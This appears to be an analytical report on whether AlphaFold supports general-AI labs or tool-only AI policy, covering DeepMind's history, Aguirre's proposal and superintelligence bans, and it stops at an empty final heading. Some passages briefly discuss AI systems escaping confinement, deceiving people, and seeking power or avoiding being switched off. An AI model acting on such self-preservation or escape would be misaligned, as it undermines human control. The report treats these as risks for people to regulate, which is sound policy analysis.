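# Does AlphaFold vindicate general-AI labs or tool-only development?

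## AlphaFold, general-AI labs and the tool-only proposal

AlphaFold is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the order of its chemical building blocks. The London company DeepMind built it, and two of its makers shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the second version. AlphaFold is often cited in debates about AI policy. Some people want governments to permit powerful AI tools for science and medicine but forbid general AI, meaning a system that can do nearly any cognitive task a person can. AlphaFold does only one job and does it extremely well, so it looks like evidence that the benefits can come without general AI. Defenders of the companies that pursue general AI reply that one of those companies made AlphaFold, and that a world restricted to tools might never have had it.

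### What AlphaFold predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in about twenty common kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do in the body. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids from the gene. Finding the shape is much harder and can take years of laboratory work for a single protein, according to Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved*, a 2023 interview with DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis.

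Calculating the shape from the sequence would save those years, but there are too many possible shapes to check each one. If each link in the chain could take only three positions, a chain of 100 links would have 3 to the power of 100 possible shapes, about 5 followed by 47 zeros, and some proteins have thousands of links. Yet real proteins fold in milliseconds or less, so they must reach their final shape without trying every possibility. Researchers had worked on predicting that shape since the 1970s, with some success.

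AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure from its sequence without simulating how the protein folds. DeepMind trained it on sequences and on structures that laboratories had already measured and deposited in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, and from these it learned which shapes go with which sequences. It takes minutes or hours to predict the structure for a new sequence. It also gives a confidence score for each amino acid, so a biologist who knows nothing about machine learning can tell which parts of the prediction to rely on.

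### From a Go match to the Nobel Prize

Accounts differ on when the project began. Hassabis told Scientific American that it started roughly the day after his team came home from Seoul, where DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016. Randolph's August 2026 article, *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, puts the start in 2018. The earlier date is more likely, since Hassabis was there and a working version was already competing in 2018. But Hassabis slightly overstates how long the work took. He counts "five or six years" before the 2020 contest, which was less than five years after the Seoul match.

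The contest is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Every two years its organisers give research groups the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have measured but not yet released. The groups send in predictions, and assessors compare them with the measurements. The main score, GDT, reflects how closely a prediction matches the measured structure, on a scale from 0 to 100.

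The first AlphaFold entered the CASP contest in 2018 and did, in Hassabis's words, "a good deal better than anyone had done before". About six months later the team concluded that this design would never reach the atomic accuracy that experimenters needed, and started over. For another six months to a year the new system, AlphaFold 2, was worse than the old one. By the 2020 contest it was far better, and it dominated the field. John Moult, the computational biologist who co-founded CASP, said that year that AlphaFold had "largely solved" the structure-prediction problem.

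That verdict applies to the problem CASP posed. Many proteins work as parts of larger assemblies or switch between several shapes, and Randolph reports that researchers still struggle to predict those changes.

DeepMind opened a free public database of predicted protein structures in 2021 and expanded it in 2022 to about 200 million structures, covering nearly every protein then known. AlphaFold 3, released in May 2024, also predicts how proteins interact with other molecules, including DNA, RNA and potential drugs. In October 2024, Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, won half of a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold 2, and David Baker of the University of Washington won the other half for computational protein design (The Next Web, *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*, 2026). The same article reports that more than two million scientists in 190 countries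 have used AlphaFold 2.

### The company and its people

DeepMind's founders set it up in 2010 to build general AI, and Google bought it in 2014. It became Google DeepMind in 2023, when it merged with another Google research group. The company's critics and admirers agree on its purpose. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, lists DeepMind with OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies founded specifically to develop general AI. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) gives DeepMind's mission as "to solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else". An organisation with such a declared aim is a general-AI lab, whatever else it builds.

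Three people from Google DeepMind come up repeatedly in the dispute, and two of them changed jobs in 2026. Demis Hassabis was chief executive until August and is now chairman, as well as chief scientist of the parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu runs daily operations. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hassabis told staff he believes general AI is close, and that he will spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company.

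Jumper trained as a theoretical chemist and took charge of AlphaFold six months after finishing his doctorate. In June 2026 he announced that he was leaving for Anthropic, another general-AI lab. Neither he nor the company said at the time what he would do there. Pushmeet Kohli, a computer scientist, has led DeepMind's science programme, which applies AI to research problems such as protein structure prediction.

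### Narrow systems, general AI and tools

A narrow AI system is built for one kind of task and needs retraining to do a different one. Aguirre gives AlphaFold as an example, alongside chess programs and image-recognition software.

General AI lies at the other extreme, and its boundary is much less clear. Aguirre counts a system as fully general only if it performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at or above the level of top experts, which is a higher bar than the ordinary "nearly any task a person can do". Language models such as Claude and Gemini fall between AlphaFold and that bar, because they handle a wide range of work, including tasks that nobody specifically trained them for. Aguirre expects that people will never all agree on whether or when general AI has arrived.

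Tool AI is a broader category than narrow AI, and much of the policy argument depends on the difference. Aguirre sorts systems by three properties: autonomy (how far a system acts without human direction), generality (how many kinds of task it covers) and capability (how well it does them). Tool AI remains controllable because it lacks a high degree of at least one of these. AlphaFold is highly capable, but it is neither general nor autonomous, since it covers a single field and does nothing until someone gives it a sequence. A self-driving car could also qualify as tool AI because it is autonomous but narrow. So could a very knowledgeable question-answering system that takes no actions of its own, even though it is not narrow. Advocates of tool AI can therefore accept systems much more general than AlphaFold, provided people can reliably control them.

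Hassabis also uses the word "tool", in its everyday sense. In an October 2024 telephone interview (Nobel Prize, *Demis Hassabis*, 2024), he said he had always thought that AI, built in the right way, could be "the ultimate tool to help scientists", and hoped AlphaFold was "a first example". He uses the word for both AlphaFold and the far more general AI he has spent his career pursuing.

A general-purpose method is a technique that people can use in many fields. The best-known example is the transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that underlies almost every modern language model. Using such a method does not make a system general, just as an electric motor does not make a dishwasher a general machine. Hassabis has described DeepMind's mission as developing "general-purpose algorithms that could be applied across many, many problems", which could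 mean either a collection of widely useful methods or a single system that does everything. A law might treat the two very differently.

### Three versions of a tool-only regime

A tool-only regime is a set of rules that allows tool AI and forbids general AI. Proposals differ in what they would outlaw, and the AlphaFold example is a stronger objection to some than to others.

Aguirre would ban AI systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable. He would cap the computing that goes into any AI system at 10^27 arithmetic operations, and also cap the speed at which it runs. Developers of systems that combine the three properties would be liable for harm whether or not they were at fault, but developers of narrow, weak or passive systems could claim exemption from that rule. Licensing requirements would be stricter for more capable systems.

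Aguirre's proposal would easily allow AlphaFold. He estimates that it used about a hundred-thousandth of the computing of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, which works out to roughly one five-millionth of his cap. However, he suggests that an expert virology system should face closer scrutiny even if it is narrow and passive. He also endorses a stricter plan, *A Narrow Path*, which would route all frontier AI development through a single international body.

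**A ban on superintelligence only.** In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence, which has drawn more than 71,000 signatures. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The accompanying text, reprinted in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, presents AI tools as the welcome alternative. The Statement is close in spirit to a tool-only regime, but read literally it would let a company build a system that merely equals people, so a general-AI lab could do a great deal of work before the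 ban applied.

A bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligence would also cover general AI because of how it defines superintelligence. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office announced the bill on 3 September 2026, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, as a permanent ban on superintelligent AI with a temporary pause on advanced AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, so a system would only have to match human performance to count.

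The pause would last until a new federal regulator set safety rules, and companies would have to submit plans to the regulator before starting development. Representative Greg Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he hoped for "medical breakthroughs", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He evidently expects work like AlphaFold to continue.

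**A ban on the goal.** A regime could also forbid organisations to pursue general AI at all, whatever they had built so far. Aguirre, the Statement's signatories and the bill's sponsors all define what they would prohibit by what a system can do, not by what an organisation hopes to build. A ban on the goal still matters here because it would most clearly have stopped DeepMind. It would have applied from the company's first day, since the founders' stated purpose was to build general AI. In 2016 DeepMind had a program that played Go and a plan to work on proteins, and neither was close to what the other two bans would prohibit.

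A ban on a kind of system might have a similar effect, but more slowly. If investors fund a laboratory and researchers join it because its long-term goal is to build such a system, outlawing the system could keep them away long before anyone broke the law. The strength of this effect is an empirical question that can't be answered from the wording of a bill.

### The claims inside the rejoinder

The reply from defenders of general-AI labs ("the rejoinder") contains three claims that need different evidence.

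The historical claim that a general-AI lab made AlphaFold is undisputed. Even Aguirre, who wants to stop general AI, lists DeepMind among the companies founded to build it and AlphaFold among the narrow systems.

The causal claim is that without such a lab AlphaFold would have come much later or not at all. These are very different losses. The historical claim does not establish either, since a lab can be first to a result that others were about to reach. If a university group would have matched AlphaFold 2 within two years, the general-AI lab gets credit for two years of earlier access. Those years would matter to a malaria researcher, but giving them up would be a small loss if general AI is as dangerous as its opponents believe. A delay of twenty years would be much harder to dismiss. The causal claim therefore depends on what DeepMind contributed that others lacked, and on whether that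 came from the pursuit of general AI or only from money and good management.

The policy claim is that a tool-only regime would therefore forfeit discoveries of this kind. Even if only DeepMind could have built AlphaFold when it did, three more things would have to be true for this claim to hold. The regime would have to stop such a lab from forming or doing its work, which is plausible for a ban on pursuing general AI but doubtful for a ban on superintelligence alone. There would have to be no other funder, public or private, ready to take the lab's place. And future discoveries would have to depend on general-AI labs at least as much as AlphaFold did. That dependence could grow if general systems begin to make discoveries themselves, or shrink now that AlphaFold has shown universities and drug companies what a narrow system can do. The two sides dispute both the causal claim and the policy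 claim, and settling one would not settle the other.

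## The case that AlphaFold vindicates general-AI labs

In 2010, DeepMind's founders pitched investors a two-step plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Investors "were quite confused", Hassabis recalled at Stanford in a conversation that McDowell (2026) published, "but we really meant it". He meant building general AI, ideally learning how minds work in the process, and then using it to answer the big open questions in science and medicine. There were too many of those questions for anyone to tackle in a lifetime, so he decided to build a tool that would help the experts in every field.

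Read literally, DeepMind's plan is to build general AI first and then use it for science. But DeepMind finished AlphaFold 2 in 2020, when nobody had general AI, so its success can't show that the second step works as planned. It could still show that a lab working towards general AI produces valuable tools along the way, and defenders of general-AI labs need only this weaker claim. Hassabis seems to share this view, since he told the Stanford audience that he would have liked to build general AI slowly and "break off bits" for specialised systems like AlphaFold.

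### Why a board game came first

Hassabis took AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol in 2016 as the signal to turn to science. He cared more about how a program would have to win than about the victory itself. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined brute-force search with rules of thumb that its makers wrote. That approach never worked for Go, where every piece has the same value and strong players rely on patterns and intuition. A program that mastered Go would have to learn its own judgement, and the method it used to learn might carry over to other subjects.

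AlphaGo also produced strategies that nobody had found in more than 2,000 years of play, most famously Move 37 in the second game. Hassabis took this as the sign he had been waiting for that AI could come up with something new. In a magazine essay with the Google executive James Manyika, he wrote that "the techniques and methods were in place" to start on open problems in science, with protein folding at the top of the list (Hassabis and Manyika (2024), in *AI will help us understand the very fabric of reality*).

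### The recipe in the Nobel lecture

In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) gave three conditions that make a problem suitable for AI. It should have too many possible answers to check one by one. It should have a clear objective, so that a program can tell a better answer from a worse one. And it should have plenty of data, or an accurate and efficient simulator that can generate more.

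When a problem meets these conditions, the program first learns a model of which answers are plausible. It then uses the model to search only a small part of the space, guided by the objective. In AlphaGo, a neural network picked out promising moves, and a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search searched ahead along those lines of play. Hassabis presented finding the best molecule as the same kind of task as finding the best Go move.

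| | Go | Protein structure | Drug design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | About 10^170 board positions | About 10^300 shapes for a typical protein | Every compound a chemist might make |
| Objective | Win the game | Find the shape with the lowest free energy, where the protein comes to rest | Bind to the right place on a protein without side effects |
| Data or simulator | Human games, then games the program played against itself | About 170,000 measured structures | Chemical data, often too scarce to be enough alone |

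AlphaFold 2 fits the recipe more loosely than the table suggests. DeepMind trained it to reproduce measured structures, not to calculate a protein's free energy and find the minimum. It produces a shape directly and refines it over several passes, rather than exploring a tree of alternatives. It shares with AlphaGo the broad idea that a trained network can make an impossibly large space of possibilities manageable. That idea is substantial, but sharing it is very different from reusing the Go program.

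The approach doesn't require general AI. The clear objective and good data it relies on also make a narrow system likely to be enough.

### Root nodes and proof points

Many problems meet the three conditions, so DeepMind also considers how valuable a solution would be. Hassabis pictures all knowledge as a tree, in which a root node problem is a scientific problem whose solution opens new branches of research (Hassabis and Manyika (2026), in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*). He counts protein folding as one because it leads to drug discovery and the understanding of disease. His other candidates include fusion energy, weather, materials design and fundamental mathematics.

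The "root node" is the problem that AlphaFold largely solved. Hassabis's colleague Manyika calls AlphaFold itself the "first proof point" for Hassabis's vision of AI in science, and Hassabis called it a proof point for a new era of "digital biology" in his Nobel lecture. Lichtenberg (2026) uses "proof of concept" in the same way in *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead*.

The ideas that protein folding was a root node problem and that AlphaFold is a proof point for AI are easy to conflate, which makes the case for general-AI labs look stronger than it is. Because protein folding was a root node problem, any delay in solving it would have held back the research that depended on it. But a university team with an equally good system would have made the same further research possible, so this gives no special credit to DeepMind's kind of organisation. As a proof point,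 AlphaFold shows that AI can solve a problem of this kind, but it doesn't establish who has to build the AI.

### Who makes the argument

The full rejoinder is surprisingly hard to find in print. Hassabis supplies the history and many of the premises, but in these lectures and interviews he does not argue that a tool-only regime would have prevented AlphaFold. The blogger Blake Crosley comes close to making the historical half of the argument. In *Engineering Philosophy*, Crosley (2026) describes the strategy as building a general learning system instead of a narrow one and then applying it to the hardest problems in science, and he thinks DeepMind's record supports it. But AlphaFold was a narrow system that DeepMind designed for proteins.

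Critics of the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence mostly make other arguments. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, debated the Statement with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute (Shapira, in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*). Ball's main objection was that any legal definition of superintelligence would ban things people want. He imagined a future model that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics and advanced several sciences without threatening anyone, and worried that a ban would cover it. Tegmark brought up AlphaFold as an example of the controllable tools he wants more of, and Ball did not respond that a general-AI lab had made it.

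On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ball called systems like AlphaFold "narrow superintelligences". He could have used AlphaFold to support his point about definitions, because a carelessly written ban on superhuman AI might cover such systems. The definitions in the Statement and in the Sanders–Casar bill avoid this problem because both require broad abilities.

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, argues for a premise that the rejoinder needs. In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, he responds to a proposed treaty against superintelligence by arguing that no test separates research that leads to superintelligence from other advanced AI research, so the only effective ban would stop all advanced AI research. If he is right, even a ban aimed at a far-off kind of system could have applied to DeepMind in 2016. But Kaplan doesn't use AlphaFold's origins to make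 this argument.

The four arguments below are therefore partly reconstructions. Hassabis and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, state most of the premises, but others have to draw the conclusion about tool-only rules. Even if every premise is true, some of the arguments support a wider group of organisations than general-AI labs.

### The argument from methods

The argument that AlphaFold vindicates general-AI labs is mainly Hassabis's. AlphaFold depended on techniques and skills that DeepMind had developed on other problems. DeepMind had them because it wanted general AI and so preferred methods that would work on any problem. If nobody else would have had them for many years, AlphaFold would have come much later without a general-AI lab. This report has supplied that last condition to complete the argument.

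DeepMind's early work on Atari video games shows this preference. The team began with Pong, in which two players bat a ball back and forth, and gave its program only the roughly 20,000 pixels on the screen. DeepMind withheld the ball's position, which an engineer who only wanted to win at Pong would have supplied, because a program that learns from raw input can move on to other games. Learning this way was slow. For what felt to Hassabis like six months (he allows that it may have been two), the program could not win a single point, and the company was running out of its couple of million dollars. Before this, he says, researchers had mostly used reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and reward, on toy problems.

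DeepMind followed the same preference when it moved from AlphaGo to its successor, AlphaZero. It removed the human games and Go-specific knowledge that AlphaGo had relied on, and the new program could learn other games besides Go. With AlphaFold, the company went partly in the opposite direction. There was too little protein data to learn everything from scratch, so the team built in known chemistry, such as the angles of chemical bonds and the rule that atoms can't overlap. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Hassabis called both AlphaGo and AlphaFold hybrid systems and said that getting a learning component to work well with a handcrafted one is "pretty tricky to do". DeepMind may have carried this skill over from games to proteins even where it didn't reuse the code.

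DeepMind's experience with other projects may also have given it the confidence to persist with AlphaFold. Hassabis told Scientific American that when the early AlphaFold 2 was performing worse than its predecessor, he could remember other DeepMind projects that had gone through a similar "valley of death" and recovered.

If its premises are true, the argument supports anyone who develops general-purpose methods on a large scale, whether they want general AI, want better translation software, or are curious about learning. To single out general-AI labs, a defender has to show that the goal of general AI led to methods that other motives would not have produced. The Pong decision is decent evidence that it did. But an academic group interested in learning for its own sake might have made the same choice, though it would have lacked the scale.

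The methods argument is strongest against the strictest proposals. *Why a research ban?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes research into more powerful and efficient AI algorithms as lethal to humanity. Its example is a 2017 paper, evidently the one on the transformer, which AlphaFold 2 also used. A ban on such research in 2016 would have left anyone trying to build AlphaFold 2 without one of its components, while a ban on general systems that still allowed methods research would not have.

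### The argument from talent

Sam Altman gives the clearest account of how the goal of general AI attracts people, although he is talking about OpenAI. "The pitch was just come build AGI," he said in Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT's First Two Years* (2025). His interviewer noted that OpenAI had often recruited top researchers for much less money than its competitors offered. Altman thinks the pitch worked because it sounded heretical, which put off 99% of people but not the original thinkers. In another interview, transcribed by The Singju Post, he added that "there wasn't really anywhere else for them to go", so OpenAI could gather them in one place.

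One argument is that DeepMind's goal of building general AI attracted unusually able people who would not have joined a company that predicted protein structures, and that AlphaFold needed those people. DeepMind had been recruiting for general AI for five years before OpenAI existed. According to TIME, its co-founder Shane Legg persuaded his former supervisor, Marcus Hutter, to join in 2019. Hutter is known for a mathematical theory of general intelligence, and he seems unlikely to have joined a protein company. His case also shows a weakness in the argument, because people drawn by general intelligence are not necessarily the people who solve a biology problem. The AlphaFold 2 team had to bring in biologists, chemists and biophysicists.

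Of the four arguments, this one depends most on the goal of building general AI. A rich laboratory with a dull mission would not attract the same people, so the premises, if true, support general-AI labs in particular. But another extraordinary goal, such as curing all disease, might have attracted them just as well.

Altman's explanation also limits how well the argument applies to the future. The pitch attracted original people because almost everyone else thought it was crazy, and that advantage fades once several of the world's best-known companies have the same goal. So even if the argument correctly explains why DeepMind succeeded in the 2010s, it may be of little use for judging what a tool-only regime would lose today.

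Hassabis has also given a more ordinary explanation for DeepMind's recruiting. He told Fortune (2026) that he kept the company in London mainly because he knew the talent was there, and that he expected to have "the field to ourselves for about four or five years". Any ambitious AI company in London would have had that advantage, whatever it was trying to build.

### The argument from capital

The strongest version of this argument is that investors will accept years of losses in pursuit of general AI because it could be worth so much. Their money can therefore pay for science that no ordinary investor would fund. Research like AlphaFold needs expensive computing long before it earns anything, if it ever does.

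Altman put the investor's side of this bluntly when he told Stanford students in 2024 that he didn't care whether OpenAI burned $500 million, $5 billion or $50 billion a year, because "we're making AGI" and it was going to be expensive (Fortune, 2024). The link to science is again a reconstruction, because he was not talking about proteins.

DeepMind's history gives this case mixed support. The goal of building general AI attracted little money at first. Investors were confused, and the company's bank balance shrank during the Pong experiments. Long-term funding came with Google. Cleo Abram, who hosts the interview series Huge Conversations, says Hassabis sold to Google specifically because it promised to let DeepMind focus on scientific research. Google's executives later agreed to give AlphaFold's predictions away, which Hassabis doubts every company would have done.

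When the Nobel Prize interviewer asked Hassabis whether it mattered that DeepMind was a private company, he said he didn't think so. He said great science can happen anywhere, but new fields need a lot of computers, "so why not tap into private sector" money to pay for them? He was defending corporate funding for science and did not mention general AI.

The capital argument supports large, well-funded laboratories in general. A government or wealthy foundation with the same budget and patience would also meet every requirement the argument identifies for AlphaFold. To make the argument specific to general-AI labs, a defender must add that only the prospect of general AI persuades anyone to spend on this scale, which is a claim about funders that evidence could settle.

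Even with that addition, the argument is limited because funders who are patient about general AI have no particular commitment to protein research. Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team in 2026, as Randolph reported, after the system had largely achieved its purpose.

### The argument from breadth

Hassabis has long kept a list of scientific problems that might suit the kinds of algorithms DeepMind builds. Protein folding has been on it since his student days in the 1990s, when a biologist friend talked about it obsessively. The argument from breadth generalises from that list. The argument is that a lab that wants its methods to work everywhere looks across fields for problems that suit them, and so finds opportunities overlooked by specialists, who look for the next step within their own field.

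DeepMind's other projects fit this description. The Nobel lecture lists work on eye disease, genetic mutations, the control of plasma in fusion reactors, new materials, weather forecasting and faster matrix multiplication. No institute for protein research would have taken on all of these. Hassabis also hired from many fields, and he described the company to the Nobel Prize interviewer as a "melting pot" of machine learning, engineering, physics, biology and philosophy.

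The claim about neglected problems needs correcting for AlphaFold, since specialists had been working on protein folding for decades. DeepMind may instead have seen sooner than others that the problem was ready to be solved. Hassabis says most people thought it would be at least 10 or 20 years before there was enough data and the right kind of algorithm. Someone who had just watched a learned model master Go had reason to think otherwise. This version of the argument is more believable, though it depends on Hassabis's memory of what other people expected.

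Hassabis has also said that he modelled the melting pot on Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, whose scientists invented the transistor. Bell Labs brought many disciplines together under a rich and patient owner, and it had no plan to build general AI. So even if all its premises are granted, the breadth argument supports large cross-disciplinary laboratories in general, and pursuing general AI is only one way to create them.

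### The four arguments combined

Considered separately, these arguments do not depend closely on the goal of general AI, except for the one from talent. A defender can reply that they should be considered together, because AlphaFold needed general-purpose methods, unusual people, long-term funding and a view across many fields, all in one organisation for more than four years. Universities have some of these and pharmaceutical companies have others. The pursuit of general AI may be the only thing that has brought them all together in AI research, because its promise is large enough to justify the spending and broad enough to justify hiring biologists and philosophers alongside engineers.

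This combined argument is also a reconstruction, and probably the best version of the causal claim. If its premises are true, it supports general-AI labs specifically. But it depends heavily on the word "only", so it fails if even one organisation with a different purpose had assembled the same ingredients, or could have done so at a reasonable cost.

AlphaFold counts against tool-only rules only if those rules would have stopped a general-AI lab from building it, and Kaplan's premise bears on whether they would have. If regulators can in fact tell research on general AI from research on narrow systems, a lab could go on building narrow systems under the ban. The loss would then be the extra talent and money that the goal of general AI had attracted, which might be large or small.

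## The answer from advocates of tool-only AI

Kaplan doubted that anyone could ban research on general AI without banning most other advanced AI research. Aguirre answers in *Keep the Future Human* that governments should regulate finished systems and the computing behind them, and leave research topics mostly alone. He therefore has to say which systems are dangerous and why. AlphaFold would easily qualify as a permitted system.

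### Where Aguirre puts the danger

Aguirre reads the initials AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence (meaning capability). Plenty of software has one of these to a high degree, but so far only people have all three. He thinks the combination explains why one person can take over another's whole job while a chess program can't. A machine with all three could replace people wholesale.

It would also be very hard to supervise. People can check a system that only answers questions, or one that acts alone within a small field. Aguirre compares the problem to running a company where everyone else works a hundred times faster than the chief executive. The chief executive could still give orders but would have little idea how the staff were carrying them out.

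Narrowness also makes a system more predictable. A strong chess program makes moves that nobody foresees, but it can only play chess. GPT-4's developers trained it to generate text, and it turned out to have abilities they had neither planned nor predicted. AlphaFold is more like the chess program, because its output is always a structure, even when that structure is surprising or wrong.

The table applies the scheme to Aguirre's own examples. He classes AlphaFold as narrow AI, and its place beside AlphaGo follows from his definitions.

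| System | Properties present to a high degree | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Auction-bidding bot | Autonomy | Easy exemption from strict liability |
| Small language model | Generality | Easy exemption from strict liability |
| AlphaGo, AlphaFold | Capability | Easy exemption from strict liability |
| Expert virology system | Capability | Closer scrutiny, because of what it could help someone make |
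| Self-driving car | Autonomy, and capability at driving | Existing vehicle rules, no added liability |
| Limited personal assistant | Autonomy and generality | Ordinary liability |
| Question-answering system that takes no actions | Generality and capability | Ordinary liability, with careful management |
| Full general AI | All three | Forbidden until its developers can guarantee control |
| Superintelligence | All three, far beyond human level | Forbidden, with limits on computing as a backstop |

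### What he would allow, restrict and forbid

Aguirre would permit research assistants, coding assistants, and even general systems that work at about human level, provided people can reliably control them. Developers could also join several components into a larger system, with people and ordinary software checking the steps between them. The whole system might be both general and capable, although no component would come close to general AI.

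His fairly strict definition of control requires people to make the important decisions themselves. Where a system does act alone, he wants its developers to state the probability that it will exceed its limits and justify that number, as engineers do for aircraft. Control is barely an issue with AlphaFold, since a biologist decides which structures to predict and how to use the predictions.

The first restriction would require developers to report any model that used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. By Aguirre's estimate, AlphaFold used about one fifty-thousandth of that. His cap also comes with a speed limit of 10^20 operations per second, roughly 30,000 times what he thinks the original GPT-4 needed to keep pace with human thought.

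His proposal also relies heavily on strict (no-fault) liability for systems with all three properties. Each company involved could owe the full damages, executives could in some cases face criminal charges, and a judge could order a halt. He hopes these penalties will deter companies from building general AI until they can show that it is safe. The exemption is easiest to claim for a system that, like AlphaFold, lacks two of the properties.

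He would also ban some kinds of systems, including those that copy themselves, are designed to escape confinement, or deliberately deceive people.

Aguirre admits that the cap on computing may not last. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold each year. If the same held for the most capable systems, a fixed cap would soon permit what it was meant to prevent, so regulators would have to keep lowering it. Even if they lowered it 2.5-fold each year, it would take about 17 years to reach the level of AlphaFold 2, though it would reach the level of larger successors sooner.

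### What he expects to lose

In "Engineering the future," the chapter of *Keep The Future Human* on what to build instead of general AI, Aguirre predicts that "we may lose surprisingly little" by stopping short of it. He would give better tools to the nuclear physicists and medical researchers we already have. Some of the most capable AI systems, including those for scientific prediction, are already narrow and use far less computing than the limits he proposes would allow.

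AlphaFold fits this picture well. It supplied a missing piece of information, and biologists who knew how to use it did the remaining work. But it is a favourable case, because protein structure roughly met Hassabis's conditions for a problem that suits AI, and a prediction was useful as soon as it was accurate. One success of this kind can show that narrow tools sometimes deliver enormous benefits, but not that people would lose little in other fields by building only tools.

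### Tegmark and von Wendt

Max Tegmark relies more heavily on AlphaFold and defines a tool more loosely. His 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars* argues against an American race with China to build general AI. He counts any AI as a tool if people can control it and it helps them reach particular goals, and he writes that "Tool AI just won the Nobel Prize". He says the prize was for AlphaFold's potential to revolutionise medicine, although the committee gave it for predicting protein structures.

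This definition doesn't require a tool to be narrow. General AI fails it only because nobody yet knows how to control such a system. This focus on control makes the policy easier to defend, since few people want AI they can't control, but it also makes AlphaFold weaker evidence for the policy. AlphaFold is narrow and easy to control, so its success is little evidence of whether a far more general tool could be both useful and controllable.

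Tegmark would let companies sell any AI tool that met national safety standards. He wants numerical standards like those for jet engines, which must average less than one failure per million hours. General AI would have to meet a similar standard, and the rules would also cover its development because the danger could arise before anyone sold it.

Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) describes him putting the choice to an audience that November. He asked who wanted AI to help cure diseases, and many hands went up. Then he asked who wanted AI that would make people economically obsolete and replace them. He called general AI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable". The exercise works as rhetoric, but it leaves out the rejoinder's question of how many cures people would give up, or wait longer for, to avoid the second outcome.

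Karl von Wendt had made a similar case on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *We don’t need AGI for an amazing future*. He thinks AlphaFold is worth more to humanity than language models are, because it can speed up medical progress. He also expects it never to seek power. He argues that an AI that pursues goals in the wider world may find that staying switched on and gaining power help with almost any goal, but to reason that way it needs a model of the world that includes itself. AlphaFold doesn't need such a model to predict a protein's shape.

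He acknowledges more openly than Tegmark that building many separate systems may be harder and more expensive than building one general system that improves itself, and that the collection might never match what a safe superintelligence could do. He also warns that interacting narrow systems could together come to behave like a general one.

These writers supply the premises for four replies to the rejoinder. The application of those premises to DeepMind is largely this report's reconstruction, as it was for the lab side.

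### The maker's ambitions

AlphaFold's predicted structures are equally useful to a malaria researcher whatever DeepMind hoped to build next. AlphaFold runs without a general AI system, and using it doesn't commit anyone to DeepMind's larger plan. Similarly, a pacifist can use GPS without giving up pacifism, even though the US military built it for its own purposes.

Defenders of the labs can accept all of this and still ask who would build the next AlphaFold. A pacifist who wanted to abolish the military in the 1970s would have had to say who else would launch the satellites. Similarly, someone who would have stopped DeepMind from pursuing general AI has to say who else would have built AlphaFold, and when.

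Advocates of tool-only AI can add that someone has to pay for a free tool. According to Fortune, Hassabis has argued that commercial success is vital if Google DeepMind is to keep offering resources like AlphaFold for free. This argument favours profitable companies, whether or not they want general AI.

The reply therefore succeeds against anyone who treats AlphaFold's origin as an endorsement of general AI. It leaves the causal claim where it was.

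### General methods and general systems

Aguirre puts AlphaFold 2 and the best-known chatbots in different categories, even though both use the transformer. Developers train essentially all modern neural networks by repeatedly adjusting the network's internal numbers to improve its score on a task. The difference comes from the task. A network scored on protein structures learns to predict protein structures, while one scored on predicting text of every kind becomes much broader, because predicting text well takes many abilities. A law could therefore restrict the broader kind of system without mentioning transformers.

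The lab side can answer that this distinction is clearer for a finished system than for a research programme. Someone who wants a technique to work on any problem has to try it on many problems, and will probably build more general systems along the way. DeepMind built one such system, MuZero, which it described in 2019. MuZero learned Go, chess, the Japanese game shogi and dozens of Atari video games without being told the rules. Aguirre's own table of AI types lists AlphaFold as narrow but MuZero as general-purpose.

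His cap on computing raises a further difficulty. Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing, so the research that this reply promises to leave free would make the cap less effective. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap or start restricting the research. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book favours restricting the research, and advocates of a tool-only regime that did so could no longer give this reply.

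For the years in which DeepMind built AlphaFold, though, the reply holds under Aguirre's version of the rules. He would have left the company free to study transformers and reinforcement learning, and the cap would have been so far above anything the company was doing that nobody would have needed to lower it.

### What DeepMind ran between 2016 and 2020

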